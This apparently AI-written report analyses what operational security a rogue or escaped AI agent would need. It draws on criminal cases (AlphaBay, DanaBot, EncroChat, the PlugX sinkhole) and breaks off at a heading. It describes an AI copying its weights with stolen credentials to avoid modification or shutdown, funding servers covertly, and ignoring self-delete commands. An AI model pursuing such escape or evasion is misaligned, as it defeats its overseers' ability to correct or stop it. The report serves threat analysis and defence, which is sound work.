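# Operational Security Burdens on Rogue AI Agents and Their Operators

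## What operational security is and why an escaped AI would need it

Operational security (opsec) means keeping an adversary from learning who someone is, what they own and what they are doing from the traces they leave. Armies and intelligence agencies practise it, and so do drug traffickers, terrorist groups and computer criminals. Investigators often catch such people through a lapse, such as a reused email address or a payment traceable to a bank account. In 2025 and 2026 the same problem began to arise with AI agents, programs built on an AI model that take actions on a computer to complete a task. Some people used agents to break into computer systems, and some agents did so without being told to. An AI that kept running after its developer tried to stop it would need computers, a way to pay for them and a way to communicate, and each of these would leave traces that could give it away.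 How much the need for opsec would hinder such an AI is uncertain, and much of the evidence comes from how human groups were caught.

*Operations security (OPSEC)*, a glossary entry from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, gives the official American definitions, which describe a five-step process: identify the critical information, analyse the threats, analyse the vulnerabilities, assess the risks and apply countermeasures. The critical information is mostly unclassified and consists of small observable facts that an adversary could piece together soon enough to use them.

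*Understanding OPSEC* (2023), a bulletin from the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), adds a formula: risk = threat × vulnerability × impact. A threat is anyone with the intent and capability to cause harm, a vulnerability is a weakness in protection, and impact is the resulting damage. The formula is a rule of thumb, since nobody measures these factors in real units. Because the factors multiply, a careless operation runs little risk if nobody is looking for it, and a careful one may still run a high risk if several police forces are.

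### Three situations

A trained AI model consists of a file of learned numbers, called weights, and the software that runs it. Who has to hide what depends largely on who holds that file and whose computers it runs on.

A person who misuses a hosted model, meaning one that runs on its provider's computers, is its operator, the usual word for whoever directs an AI system or a piece of malware. The operator has to hide their name, payment and purpose from the provider, which handles every request and can cut off access at any moment, while the AI has nothing of its own to protect.

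An operator who runs the model privately escapes that supervision. The model may be open-weight, meaning anyone can download it, or it may be stolen. *The Closing Window* (2026), a paper on how governments could lose the ability to restrain advanced AI, argues that leading models are small enough that even a catastrophically dangerous one could very likely run on an unmonitored computer cluster. If only a few people had the weights, authorities might be able to stop further spread, but they could hardly verify that no other copy existed. However, the operator must find hardware and conceal it, along with everything else a cybercriminal has to hide.

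Finally, there may be no operator. A rogue AI agent is an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer and of any authorised user. It could become one through self-exfiltration, which means copying its own weights to computers its developer does not control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) divides "autonomous replication" into two halves, self-exfiltration and adaptation to the new environment. Hardware is also an obstacle. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) notes that the most capable models may need specialised infrastructure, but predicts that this barrier will fall as smaller models improve and as systems use distillation, which trains a small model to imitate a large one.

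*Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* (Sourbut, 2026) sorts rogue behaviour into breaking in, breaking out, full escape and insider infiltration. In October 2026, Sourbut judged that the first two had occurred, with that year's attack on the AI company Hugging Face as his main example. He considered the other two hypothetical but perhaps near. An AI that sustains itself for long on computers it obtained alone is among the hypothetical cases.

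| What needs protecting | Person misusing a hosted model | Person running an open-weight or stolen model | AI with no one in charge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identity | Real name behind the account | Real name behind the operation | Links between its copies, accounts and machines; any human identity it borrows |
| Computers | The operator's own devices | Those devices and the hardware that runs the model | The hardware that runs the model, and the weights stored there |
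| Money | Payment for the account; criminal proceeds | Payment for hardware; criminal proceeds | Whatever funds keep the hardware running |
| Communications | Requests that pass through the provider | Traffic between operator, model and victims | Traffic between copies, and with any people it deals with |

The identity row applies differently to an AI, which has no legal name to hide and no body to put in prison. But having no legal identity also makes it harder to open accounts, because banks, exchanges and some cloud companies first verify who a customer is through know-your-customer (KYC) checks. An AI would have to avoid those firms or use a person's identity, and that person would be one more way to find it.

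### Five things such a system would have to do

Analysts of AI-run hacking have a term for the kind of system that could manage all this: a highly autonomous cyber-capable agent, or HACCA. It would attack well-defended networks over weeks or months without supervision, at a standard no lower than ten experienced hackers with several months and up to $1 million to spend. The analysts who use the term in 2026 list five core tactics that a HACCA or its operators would need:

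1. Establish and maintain infrastructure, meaning the machines and software on which the agent runs.
2. Coordinate, command and control many copies and tools at once.
3. Acquire computing power and money.
4. Evade detection and shutdown.
5. Adapt and improve its own capabilities.

This list places operational security under the fourth tactic, which understates its importance, because the other four tactics leave the traces that need hiding. A model's size alone is a problem. The weights of one large open model, Llama 3.1-405B, take up about 812 gigabytes, more than 200,000 times the 3.6 megabytes of the main program of WannaCry, the 2017 ransomware worm. Even a small compressed model of about 4 gigabytes is about a thousand times larger than WannaCry. A network's owner could notice such a file being moved, or graphics processors being kept busy running it, though the transfer is less conspicuous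 in a company that moves huge files every day.

A HACCA with no operator needs all five tactics, while one with a human operator could leave some of the work to that person, such as setting up the first machines or restoring the system after a shutdown. But each intervention gives investigators another way to trace the operator. The same analysts think this could push operators to give their systems more autonomy than they otherwise would.

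*Signals in the Noise* (2026), a paper on detecting loss of control from public sources, describes a hypothetical escape in which an AI quickly leaves many traces. An agent inside an AI company's research systems works out that a coming evaluation may lead to its modification or shutdown. Over several weeks, it submits plausible requests for more computing power and uses compromised credentials to copy its weights to outside cloud servers. It pays for more servers with cryptocurrency earned from bug bounties, which are rewards companies offer for reports of software flaws.

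By then, the AI company has a log of the requests, and the credentials have a rightful owner. The cloud firm keeps usage records, the bounty programme knows where it sent the reward, and a cryptocurrency payment usually leaves an entry on a public ledger. Any one of these might look like ordinary business, but anyone who compared them could discover the agent.

### The intruder's dilemma

People who protect computer networks have long complained that they must guard every entry, while an attacker needs only one. Richard Bejtlich (2009), in *Defender's Dilemma vs Intruder's Dilemma*, agreed but argued that intruders face a similar problem once inside. They leave a variety of indicators, and the defender needs to detect only one to begin a response. An intruder who wants to stay must therefore avoid every detection, and the chance of being noticed rises as the intrusion spreads to more machines.

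As an illustration (not Bejtlich's), suppose each compromised machine has an independent 1% chance of exposing the intruder in a given month. The chance of going unnoticed for the month on *n* machines is then 0.99ⁿ, which is 99% for one machine, about 37% for a hundred and about 5% for three hundred.

Detection on one real machine is not independent of detection on the others, though. If all of them carry the same well-hidden program, defenders either find no copies or find one and learn what to look for on the rest. The intruder may last longer than the formula predicts and then lose every machine in a day. This is correlated failure, the loss of several copies or groups together because they share a flaw. Copies of a single AI model seem likely to fail this way.

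Bejtlich cautioned that detection depends on visibility, and that security teams often do not own the machines they would need to monitor. This condition matters even more for AI, because no team owns more than a fraction of the machines on the open internet. *Containing AI Agents Is Not the Same as Controlling Them* (Verma, 2026) argues that the ability to detect loss of control has fallen behind what AI systems can do. If nobody is monitoring the machines, the 1% chance of detection in the example drops to zero, and using more machines does not raise it.

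The dilemma barely applies to an intruder who does not mean to stay. A thief who needs only an hour can still succeed if somebody finds the evidence the next morning. The burden of secrecy falls on operations that have to last, as a self-sustaining AI's would.

### What secrecy costs

Hiding takes effort and makes a group worse at whatever it is trying to do. The criminologists Carlo Morselli, Cynthia Giguère and Katia Petit described this in 2007 as a trade-off between efficiency and security. A network whose members deal freely with one another works faster than one divided into compartments, but it is easier to detect and gives the police many places to start investigating. How much security a group chooses depends partly on how long it can wait. Drug traffickers need regular income, so they accept exposure, while a terrorist cell preparing a single attack can keep quiet for a long time.

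Groups also change their behaviour under pressure. Police wiretaps of one drug network showed that its members put security ahead of efficiency once officers began targeting them. They kept working together even after their key player was arrested.

Baccara and Bar-Isaac (2006), in *How to Organize Crime*, built an economic model of the same problem. Criminals cannot take each other to court, so they have to sustain cooperation themselves, which is easier when information circulates widely in the group. But the same information makes the group more vulnerable to law enforcement. Under the model, a group can have good reason to organize as a hierarchy or as a set of separate cells.

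*The Terrorist's Dilemma* (Shapiro, 2013) draws partly on terrorist groups' internal documents to study how leaders manage people they cannot fully trust. It examines how the tools of supervision can become weaknesses that governments exploit. According to a blog summary of an article by Shapiro (Boing Boing, 2013), successful leaders from the IRA to al Qaeda kept detailed records of pay, plans and spending, and in many cases the capture of a leader unravelled the organisation. Leaders had reason to take this risk, because the alternative was a run of chaotic and self-defeating attacks by unsupervised members.

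Some of this carries over to AI. Copies of one model may need less supervision than hot-headed recruits, and they need no salary, but they still have to divide up work and report results. A model too large to sit unnoticed on a victim's machine would have to run elsewhere and control a small program on that machine. Orders and reports would travel over a command channel, which defenders know how to attack. For instance, they can redirect its traffic to their own server, called a sinkhole, and see which machines connect. Copies that communicated less would leave less for defenders to find, but they would also coordinate less well.

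Criminals can be good at hiding. Erik van de Sandt, a police officer and academic, studied their precautions in *The Deviant Security Practices of Cyber Crime* (2021), a book based on his doctoral thesis, *Deviant Security: The Technical Computer Security Practices of Cyber Criminals* (2019). He used confidential and public data about some of the most serious offenders, and started from the premise that suspects, like banks, have adversaries and so need security. He found countermeasures at every stage of a crime, from preparation to the period after it, and found them so widely available that he calls them a prime cause of the present crisis in police investigations. But he also concluded that every method of working has weaknesses, some of them unavoidable. An escaped AI would therefore not have to invent its own precautions, but copying the best human ones would still leave gaps.

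### What containment can mean

Catching a lapse in operational security does not necessarily end the operation. An operation is exposed when the people who want to stop it learn of it, interrupted when it stops for a time, and eliminated when it ends for good. These outcomes do not always happen in that order. A gang may carry on for years after the police have named it, and a cloud company's fraud check may interrupt an operation by closing an account without anyone learning what the account was for.

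The difference matters for AI because the analysts who describe HACCAs expect such a system to put survival ahead of concealment. It could lose an account or a machine, accept that defenders now know of it, and continue elsewhere. Elimination is hard because, unlike a convicted hacker in prison, whose location is known, a copy of a model can lie unused on a disk and run again later. *The Closing Window* judges that shutting down a catastrophically dangerous system that can replicate and adapt could prove extraordinarily difficult. It adds that some self-replicating systems might spread widely without being capable of large-scale harm, so elimination will not always be equally urgent.

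"Containment" can refer to any of these outcomes, or to a weaker limit on the system's size and speed. A system that keeps its use of computers low to avoid notice gets less done, and one that avoids suspicious payments has less to spend. Such limits leave the system at large, but they are useful if the feared harm requires thousands of machines or a great deal of money. They are much less useful if a few rented servers would be enough.

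## AlphaBay and DanaBot: operators identified by traces they left themselves

AlphaBay was an illegal online market, and DanaBot is malware that its makers rented to other criminals. Investigators identified the people behind both from traces those people had left themselves. AlphaBay's founder lost his market in July 2017. DanaBot came back six months after police seized its servers in May 2025. Most of the public evidence comes from court papers and has not been tested at trial. AlphaBay's founder died before he could be tried, and US prosecutors believe DanaBot's two leading defendants are in Russia.

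### AlphaBay

AlphaBay's vendors sold drugs, false identity documents, malware and firearms. The DEA's announcement of its closure, *AlphaBay, The Largest Online ‘dark Market,’ Shut Down* (2017), described it as the largest criminal marketplace on the internet. According to Lawfare's *Cybercrime Roundup*, by the end it had 40,000 vendors, 200,000 users, more than 350,000 listings and a staff of eight to ten. Between May 2015 and February 2017, the site took in about $450 million in bitcoin. Its founder, a Canadian named Alexandre Cazes, charged a 2–4% commission, which would be $9–18 million on that sum.

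The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Alexandre Cazes* (2017) describes AlphaBay as reachable only through Tor, a network that passes traffic through several relays to hide where a server or visitor is. The site accepted only digital currencies and offered "mixing" services, which pool and split coins to make payments harder to follow. Vendors had to encrypt their messages. One employee had the title of security administrator, though Cazes was "ultimately responsible" for operational security. AlphaBay told customers on its FAQ page that "protecting yourself is your responsibility".

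None of this covered the welcome email that AlphaBay's forum automatically sent to new members. According to the indictment, Cazes started building the site in July 2014 and launched it publicly that December. That month, the welcome email included his personal Hotmail address in its header, the block of technical information that mail programs normally hide. Password recovery emails included the address too. Police didn't learn of it until December 2016, according to the court complaint that The Daily Beast quoted.

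The address contained "Alex" and "91". Police found that it belonged to Alexandre Cazes, born in October 1991, as SiliconANGLE's *Pro tip* (2017) reported from the same complaint. That alone was weak evidence, since anybody can type someone else's address into a settings page. But the Los Angeles Times (2017) reported that the address also appeared on a comment site where Cazes had left a message in French. According to CoinJournal's *AlphaBay Admin Had $8 Million in Bitcoin and Altcoins*, the author of the post called himself "alpha02" and ended it with his real name and the Hotmail address. AlphaBay's administrator also used the name alpha02, so the post linked Cazes and the address to the market.

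Investigators used the name to find a LinkedIn page and a company, EBX Technologies, which they suspected was a front for AlphaBay, according to Inverse. They also traced cryptocurrency to Cazes, which helped confirm that they had the right person.

A grand jury in California indicted Cazes on 1 June 2017. The police then had to reach his laptop while it was unlocked. After the US government shut the Silk Road market in 2013, an FBI computer scientist testified that encryption would have turned the founder's machine into "a brick" if he had closed it. To get Cazes to log in, the police in Bangkok caused an outage on AlphaBay, and he logged in to its data centre as "Admin" to restart the site. *The Hunt for the Dark Web’s Biggest Kingpin, Part 5* describes officers grabbing him as he tried to run for his front door. The laptop was in his bedroom, open, unencrypted and still logged in.

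An operation that has to stay online gives its opponents this kind of opening, because its operator has to repair it when it goes down, and someone else may have chosen when that happens.

CoinDesk's *US Government Seizes Lambo and Crypto Millions from Dead Dark Web Kingpin* reported that the laptop also held files of passwords and a document in which Cazes had calculated his net worth as $23 million. About $8.8 million of this was in cryptocurrency. Like the terrorist leaders whose bookkeeping Shapiro studied, Cazes kept financial records because he was managing a large enterprise, and investigators learned from them what to look for. A court order, *Application and Order for Publication* (2017), lists a Lamborghini, a Porsche, a Mini and a BMW motorcycle by their number plates, along with accounts at Bangkok Bank. The court finished the forfeiture case in September 2018.

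Police identified Cazes in December 2016 and took AlphaBay offline about seven months later, on 5 July 2017. According to the UNODC case record, he died in Thai custody on 12 July, apparently by suicide. The market he ran counts as eliminated, but its name and the trade do not. The indictment charged only Cazes, so the security administrator, who had high-level access to the platform, may have remained free to build another market. Many customers moved to Hansa, a rival market, where new membership rose eightfold. Dutch police had secretly controlled Hansa since 20 June and were collecting intelligence on everyone who joined.

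### Why Cazes could not take the address back

Somebody at AlphaBay seems to have noticed the mistake. People who joined in later years told Inverse that their welcome emails contained no such address. But correcting the template could not remove the address from emails that earlier members had already received.

Fordham News reported an FBI agent's account of how the bureau obtained an email that Cazes had sent to an early user. An agent in Fresno, California, arrested two AlphaBay vendors, which prompted someone to leak the email. Cazes had cleaned up other traces of his name online. "For the most part, he had a lot of success," the agent said, but the Internet Archive and a few similar sites had saved earlier versions of the pages, including early uses of the email address.

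Each additional copy of the message raised the chance that one would reach the police. Suppose, for illustration, that 200 early members received it, and that each had an independent 1% chance of keeping it and one day showing it to the police. The chance that at least one would do so is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. Cazes could not lower this chance after December 2014, because he controlled none of the mailboxes.

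The old copies became more dangerous to him as AlphaBay grew. In December 2014 it was one new market among several, and few officers would have cared who ran it. Two years later it was a leading target, and an arrested vendor or a rival had good reason to trade whatever he knew. In the terms of the ODNI's formula, the threat grew while the vulnerability stayed the same. Founders also tend to make such mistakes early, before they have procedures or much reason to think anyone is looking.

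Only part of this applies to an AI. The Hotmail address helped investigators because Cazes had used it under his own name, and an escaped AI would have no earlier private life to be linked to. It would have a history on its developer's computers, though, and after leaving it could no longer access the records of any clumsy first attempts there.

### DanaBot

DanaBot is malware that can steal passwords, record keystrokes and the screen, and interfere with online banking sessions. The security company Proofpoint first reported it in May 2018. Its administrators rented it to other criminals, whom they called affiliates, for $3,000 to $4,000 a month, and the price included support and storage for the stolen data.

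On 22 May 2025, a US court unsealed charges against 16 people over the DanaBot malware. In the U.S. Department of Justice's *16 Defendants Federally Charged in Connection with DanaBot Malware Scheme*, prosecutors put the damage at $50 million or more and the number of infected computers at over 300,000. The U.S. Department of Justice's *United States of America v. Aleksandr Stepanov* (2022), an indictment from September 2022, lists fifteen of the defendants, eight of them only by nickname. A separate complaint from March 2022 charged the sixteenth, Artem Kalinkin. Prosecutors have not proved these allegations in court.

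The complaint in *United States of America v. Artem Aleksandrovich Kalinkin* (Peterson, 2022) contains the fullest account of how DanaBot's operators gave themselves away. Elliott Peterson, the FBI agent who wrote it, drew on copies of the gang's servers that he had obtained through US warrants and requests to foreign authorities. Some of those servers spread the malware, some sent orders to infected machines, and some relayed traffic to hide the group's activity. The most useful were the "back-end" servers, where affiliates logged in to look through the data DanaBot had stolen.

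Peterson found computers belonging to the gang among the hundreds of thousands of victims. Some members had infected their own machines on purpose, to test or improve the malware. Others seemed to have done it by accident, which Peterson calls "one of the hazards of committing cybercrime". In both cases, DanaBot copied the contents of their machines to the server.

One of these computers had the user name "onx". On Russian-language criminal forums, a man calling himself "Onix" or "Grandmaster" handled sales and support for DanaBot. Peterson had several reasons to think that the machine was his and that he was no ordinary victim:

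- The computer was in Russia, and DanaBot had infected very few machines there. Nearly all of those few appeared to be in use for testing or developing the malware.
- It had caught DanaBot several times, under different affiliates' numbers. Peterson had never seen this happen to a genuine victim.
- Its browsing history showed frequent visits to a service that checks whether antivirus products recognise a malicious file.

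The first of these is an odd result of caution. Sophisticated Russian-speaking groups often avoid victims in Russia, and Peterson thought DanaBot's makers had done the same. With so few real victims in the country, their own machines were easy to pick out.

DanaBot had also recorded the computer's internet address and the user of "onx" logging in to an Apple account and a Google account. Peterson obtained the contents of both accounts with search warrants. The access logs for both accounts showed the same internet address. The Apple account held hundreds of photographs of computer screens, including one of a messaging program signed in as "onix" and "grandmaster" at the same time, and another of an administrator's login to DanaBot. It also held work emails and invoices in Kalinkin's name, and photographs of his driving licence and passport.

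Like Cazes, Kalinkin had left old posts that others could still find, and these gave a second way to identify him that did not depend on the malware. Researchers at the security company Intel 471 noticed that "Onix" once gave out a number on ICQ, an old messaging service. Another forum persona used the same number, and that persona's account had an email address beginning with "artem" and a date of birth that later matched the passport. Peterson explains that many criminals keep an ICQ number for years, partly because a short one is a mark of seniority. The number also appeared on a forum for Toyota Prius owners, where Peterson thought Kalinkin's father might have borrowed the account.

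### A collector that includes its owners

According to the DanaBot indictment, seven members of the conspiracy put the malware on computers they controlled between May 2018 and May 2019. One was Aleksandr Stepanov, whom prosecutors call one of the developers. The indictment does not suggest that these infections were accidental, and some were probably tests. Even a deliberate test sends the tester's personal data to the server unless the machine has none on it.

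Self-infection did not always reveal the operator's name. The first of the seven to infect his own computer went by "Pin Plus", and more than four years later the grand jury still had no other name for him. Self-infection gave investigators whatever was on the machine. It led them to Kalinkin because he used the same computer for DanaBot and for accounts that contained his passport.

The gang could hardly have avoided holding such data. Affiliates paid to have stolen information stored and searchable, so a server that kept nothing would have been useless to them. The malware would have needed a way to recognise its owners' computers so that it could skip them, and a list of those computers would also have been evidence. The same problem arises wherever an operation depends on detailed records, including the session logs that AI agents write as they work.

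DanaBot's administrators understood the value of separation, and when they made a second version for spying on diplomats, soldiers and government offices, they gave it its own servers, which sent the stolen data to Russia. The ordinary criminal version had to serve some 40 affiliates and relied partly on rented machines in countries where police could obtain copies of them. In May 2025 US agents seized its command servers, including dozens of virtual servers hosted in the United States.

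By then the FBI had known about Kalinkin for more than three years. Peterson swore his statement on 1 March 2022. Six days later, Stepanov posted a new advertisement for DanaBot on a criminal forum, with prices for basic, advanced and full kits. The administrators kept finding customers while the case against them was under seal. Even if they had known what Peterson held and changed their servers and nicknames, they could not have removed anything from his copies.

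The May 2025 seizure interrupted DanaBot but did not eliminate it. In November, researchers at the security company Zscaler found a new version, 669, and new command servers, according to *New Danabot Windows version appears in the threat landscape after May disruption* (Paganini, 2025). *DanaBot Resurfaces After Six-Month Hiatus Despite Major Takedown Operation* (ThaiCERT, 2025) reports that the rebuilt network used Tor addresses. The ransomware group LockBit also returned after a police operation against it.

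The FBI knew Kalinkin's name, face and employer, and had read his messages. Comparable knowledge led to Cazes's arrest because he lived in Thailand, where the police were willing to help. Kalinkin and Stepanov both come from Novosibirsk, Russia, and neither was in custody when the court unsealed the charges.

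## EncroChat and the PlugX worm: communications that others took over

Police found Cazes and Kalinkin by following traces that each led to one man. In 2020, French and Dutch police instead got inside EncroChat, a phone network that thousands of criminals depended on, and read their messages to each other. Three years later, a French security company paid $7 for the internet address from which the PlugX worm had received commands, and found that tens of thousands of machines were still contacting it every day. The worm had kept spreading even after it stopped receiving commands from that address.

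### EncroChat

EncroChat sold modified phones for about €1,000 each, plus €1,500 for six months of service with round-the-clock support. According to Eurojust and Europol (2020), the EU's agencies for judicial and police cooperation, the phones had no camera, microphone, GPS or USB port, and the encrypted part sat behind a second, hidden operating system. Nothing tied the device or its SIM card to the buyer's name. Messages deleted themselves from the recipient's phone, a special PIN wiped everything, and the helpdesk could also wipe a phone remotely. These features helped customers if police got hold of their phones, but did nothing against hostile software that arrived from EncroChat's own server.

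The French Gendarmerie began investigating in 2017 because its officers kept finding EncroChat phones during operations against organised crime, and it learned that the company ran its servers in France. Computer Weekly's *European Court of Justice ruling on EncroChat* reports that the servers were in a data centre in Roubaix, where investigators copied data in 2018 and 2019. According to Lannier (2026), in *EncroChat – A Judicial Chronology*, a French judge authorised the data capture on 30 January 2020, and it began on 1 April.

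According to an adviser to the Court of Justice of the European Union (2023), investigators put a Trojan, a hostile program disguised as a harmless one, on the Roubaix server. The phones installed it as a simulated update, and it sent their data to the French police. Ross's *EncroChat*, a lawyer's account of the English litigation, reports that a judge found the police had been able to send the Trojan to every EncroChat device in the world. Computer Weekly reports that it infected about half of the 66,000 phones.

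Infecting half the phones was enough to expose most of the network, because the police could read a conversation if any phone in it was infected. Suppose each phone had an independent 50% chance of infection. The police would miss a two-person conversation only if both phones escaped, so they would see 75% of such conversations (1 − 0.5²). If a customer's own phone escaped but he wrote to five others, there would be a 97% chance that at least one of their phones was passing his messages to the police.

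Britain's National Crime Agency announced in *NCA and police smash thousands of criminal conspiracies* (2020) that an international team had "cracked the company's encryption". But according to Lannier, France's highest court, the Court of Cassation, held in 2023 that the police had captured the messages in readable form and so had decrypted nothing, and it repeated the point in January 2025. Encryption protects a message on its way between two phones, but each phone still has to display it as ordinary text, which a program on the phone can copy. Language models also work on readable text, so encrypting the traffic between copies of an AI would not hide it from someone who controlled a machine running one of them.

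### What the police got from it

For about ten weeks, police read many of the messages as users sent them. Some concerned imminent violence, and the National Crime Agency said that it and its partners had dealt with more than 200 threats to life in the UK. Customers noticed that something had changed, and one wrote on a monitored phone that "this year the police are winning."

Eurojust's *Dismantling encrypted criminal EncroChat communications leads to over 6 500 arrests* (2023) gives the official totals three years after the takedown. Investigators had analysed more than 115 million messages from an estimated 60,000 users. Police had arrested 6,558 people, 197 of them "high value targets", and courts had imposed 7,134 years of imprisonment. The authorities had seized €739.7 million in cash, frozen another €154.1 million, and seized 103.5 tonnes of cocaine, 163.4 tonnes of cannabis and 923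 weapons.

On 13 June 2020 EncroChat realised that a public authority had breached its system and told all its users to throw their phones away immediately. The service ended, but the police kept the messages they had copied. By March 2023, according to the Court of Appeal's *R v Murray & Others* (2023), the UK had 950 convictions connected to EncroChat material and about 1,800 defendants awaiting trial. 4ni's *Dunmurry Man Jailed For EncroChat-Linked Drugs Offences* (2026) reports that on 5 October 2026 a Belfast court jailed a man whose home police had searched in June 2020. The National Crime Agency's *Operation Venetic* describes the case of two men who sold guns in March 2020, before the capture started. The older messages were presumably still on somebody's phone when the Trojan was installed.

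Defendants have challenged this evidence for years, partly because France treats the hacking method as a defence secret and they cannot examine it. According to Computer Weekly's *German court finds hacked EncroChat phone evidence inadmissible*, one German judge excluded the evidence partly because prosecutors had not shown that they needed to collect data from every EncroChat user in Germany. Such a ruling may help a defendant in court, but the police still know what the messages said.

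EncroChat shut down, but about nine in ten of its users had not been arrested by June 2023, even assuming that everyone arrested was a user. Some criminals used other services, including SkyECC, which police dismantled in March 2021.

The damage was so widespread because the gangs shared a supplier. Gangs that had never dealt with one another lost their secrecy in the same few weeks, an example of the correlated failure described earlier. An NCA director compared the infiltration to having "an inside person in every top organised crime group". It made sense for any single gang to buy security from a specialist, since EncroChat probably provided better security than most drug dealers could have set up themselves. But every new customer made the company a more valuable target. A large group of AI agents would have the same weakness if they all got their messages or software updates from one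 source.

### How a sinkhole works

PlugX is a remote access trojan, a program that lets an intruder browse and copy files on someone else's computer. The Hacker News (2024) reports that hackers linked to China have used it since at least 2008. The FBI's *Affidavit in Support of an Application for a Ninth Search and Seizure* (2024) attributes one version to a group called Mustang Panda, which the FBI believes the Chinese government pays.

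That version was also a worm, malware that copies itself from machine to machine. It spread on USB drives, so it could reach computers with no internet connection. In *A border-hopping PlugX USB worm takes its act on the road*, Szappanos reported outbreaks in Papua New Guinea, Ghana, Mongolia, Zimbabwe and Nigeria. All the samples in that report contacted the same internet address.

By September 2023 nobody was answering there. Aimé and Meslay (2024), in *Unplugging PlugX*, two researchers at the security company Sekoia, described how they acquired the address for $7 and put their own server behind it. This made it a sinkhole, which works as follows:

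1. **Infected machines ask for orders.** The makers of this version had written the server's address into the program. Each infected machine kept contacting that address when it was online, whether or not anyone was there.
2. **The defender takes over the address.** Sekoia could simply pay for it because the operators had let it go. If criminals still hold an address, police usually need a court order or a cooperative hosting company.
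3. **The new server picks out the malware's requests.** Any public address receives stray traffic. PlugX requests had a recognisable form, so Sekoia's server could ignore the rest.
4. **The server records who is calling.** Each request comes from an internet address, which shows roughly where the machine is and which company provides its connection.
5. **Someone warns the owners.** Senki's *PlugX Infections* explains that the Shadowserver Foundation worked with Sekoia to give network owners details of infected computers. Infosecurity Magazine's *Global Campaign Targets PlugX Malware with Innovative Portal* reports that 34 countries asked for the records.

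So far the defender has only listened, but the operators have already lost ownership of the address where their malware checks for commands.

Sekoia had expected a few thousand victims, according to The Record. Its server received about 1,000 requests a second. Over six months, the requests came from more than 2.5 million internet addresses in over 170 countries. On a typical day, 90,000 to 100,000 addresses sent requests.

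These figures count IP addresses, not machines. A laptop whose home connection changes address every few days will appear many times, while an office with fifty infected computers may appear once. The daily figure is a better guide to the number of infected machines, and Aimé and Meslay used it to describe the network as "essentially a small botnet", meaning a set of infected machines that take orders from one source.

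### Ordering the worm to delete itself

The makers of PlugX gave it a command to delete itself but no reliable way to check who was sending commands. This helped Sekoia, but it also shows that a botnet can still be dangerous after its operators abandon it, because a criminal could have bought the same control for $7. Sekoia warned, in remarks quoted by SecurityWeek, that anyone who owned the server or could intercept its traffic could turn the infected machines to new purposes.

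Sekoia left the decision to send the command to national authorities, because deleting a program from a stranger's computer raises legal problems even when the program is malware. France began removal on 18 July 2024. Of the 34 countries that had asked for records, 22 showed interest in removal and ten went through with it. In these ten countries, the sinkhole sent 59,475 deletion payloads to 5,539 internet addresses, about eleven per address. The low number of addresses did not surprise Sekoia, since the worst-affected countries did not take part and some participants had included only particular networks.

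The United States ran its own part of the operation with French help. American judges can authorise a remote search of damaged computers spread over five or more federal court districts, and the FBI obtained its first warrant on 28 August 2024. When an infected machine contacted the server, the server requested its internet address and, if the address was American, sent the command to self-delete. PlugX then removed its files, the setting that launched it at startup, and finally itself. The FBI had tested the command and found that it did not affect other files.

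The FBI could clean a machine only when it contacted the server, and each warrant lasted 14 days, so the FBI needed nine warrants, the last of which expired on 3 January 2025. Later that month, the Justice Department announced that the FBI had deleted PlugX from about 4,258 computers and networks in the United States. The FBI had counted at least 45,000 American IP addresses contacting the server since September 2023. Changing addresses probably explain much of the difference, though some must be machines the FBI never cleaned.

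The FBI also had secrets to keep, and it asked the court to seal its papers because publicity might give the hackers time to change the malware. But Aimé and Meslay had already presented their method at a conference in April 2024, and French prosecutors had announced their clean-up in July. The hackers seem not to have acted on these disclosures, since the affidavit records a "consistent rate of disinfection" up to mid-December.

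It also says that numerous American computers were still infected. The self-delete command removed the worm from the computer but left it on any USB drive, where it could infect other computers. Sekoia had written a second method that also cleaned the drive, but only if it was plugged in at the time. This method also deleted data and rearranged folders on the drive. The campaign mostly used the self-delete command. Neither method could reach a computer that never went online. Aimé and Meslay concluded that the way the worm spread made it "nearly unstoppable".

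Their sinkhole covered only one of four known servers for the worm's variants, and other hackers kept using PlugX. Whitsell (2025), of Google's threat intelligence group, described a March 2025 campaign in which another China-linked group used PlugX against diplomats in Southeast Asia.

### What the worm lost with its server

Without the server, the operators could not choose which victims to examine, fetch a file or replace the program when antivirus companies learned to recognise it. The worm still copied certain files to a hidden folder on USB drives, to collect them from offline networks, but its operators no longer had a server at that address to receive them. The worm was now useless to the spies who made it, but whoever bought the address next could still use it to exploit the infected machines.

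EncroChat let its customers arrange shipments, payments and murders across borders, and the messages they sent on it became evidence against them. Giving up phones altogether would have kept the police from intercepting their communications, but it would also have made it very hard to run an international drug business.

The more a system depends on decisions made at the other end of its communication channel, the more it suffers from losing that channel. PlugX could spread by itself but needed people for nearly everything else. An AI agent might need them for much less, because the model that makes its decisions could travel with each copy. The last column below is inference, since neither case tested it.

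| Task | PlugX worm without its server | AI agent without contact with an operator or other copies |
|---|---|---|
| Spreading | Continues on USB drives | Can continue if it finds machines able to run the model |
| Choosing what to steal or attack | Limited to the fixed rules in the program | Can continue on the agent's own judgement |
| Reacting when defenders catch on | Stops; the program stays as it was | Can try something else, within the model's ability |
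| Using what it has stolen | Stops | Can continue if the agent can spend or apply it directly |
| Dividing work among copies | Needed the server | Stops, or becomes guesswork |

The comparison holds only if the model runs on the machines that the agent has taken over. If a small program on the victim's computer relies on a model running elsewhere, cutting the connection leaves the program with no more judgement than PlugX had. The provider of a hosted model can cut that connection.

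A compressed model could travel on a USB stick, as PlugX did, but a model that small makes worse decisions than the leading ones. So for now, an agent that carries its own model to avoid relying on a communications channel is likely to be less capable.

Isolated copies also could not pool money or computing power, and two of them might attack the same company. A copy that defenders had caught could not warn the rest, which might then make the same mistake. However, copies with the same weights and instructions might arrive at similar plans without communicating, which no criminal gang can count on. Defenders with the same model could exploit this similarity by running it themselves to see what it tended to do.

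An agent with a large task would therefore have good reason to stay in touch with its copies, through a private server or something like the message boards that some AI agents have used. Defenders could look for that channel and try to read it or take it over. But they should not expect to be able to use it to make the agent delete itself, as happened with PlugX. The worm carried out any valid command from the right address, while an agent that weighs its instructions might recognise a command to delete itself as hostile and ignore it. The defenders would still have a record of which machines had connected, and could ask the owners to switch those machines off.

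## The Bitfinex and Binance thefts: stolen money that can be traced

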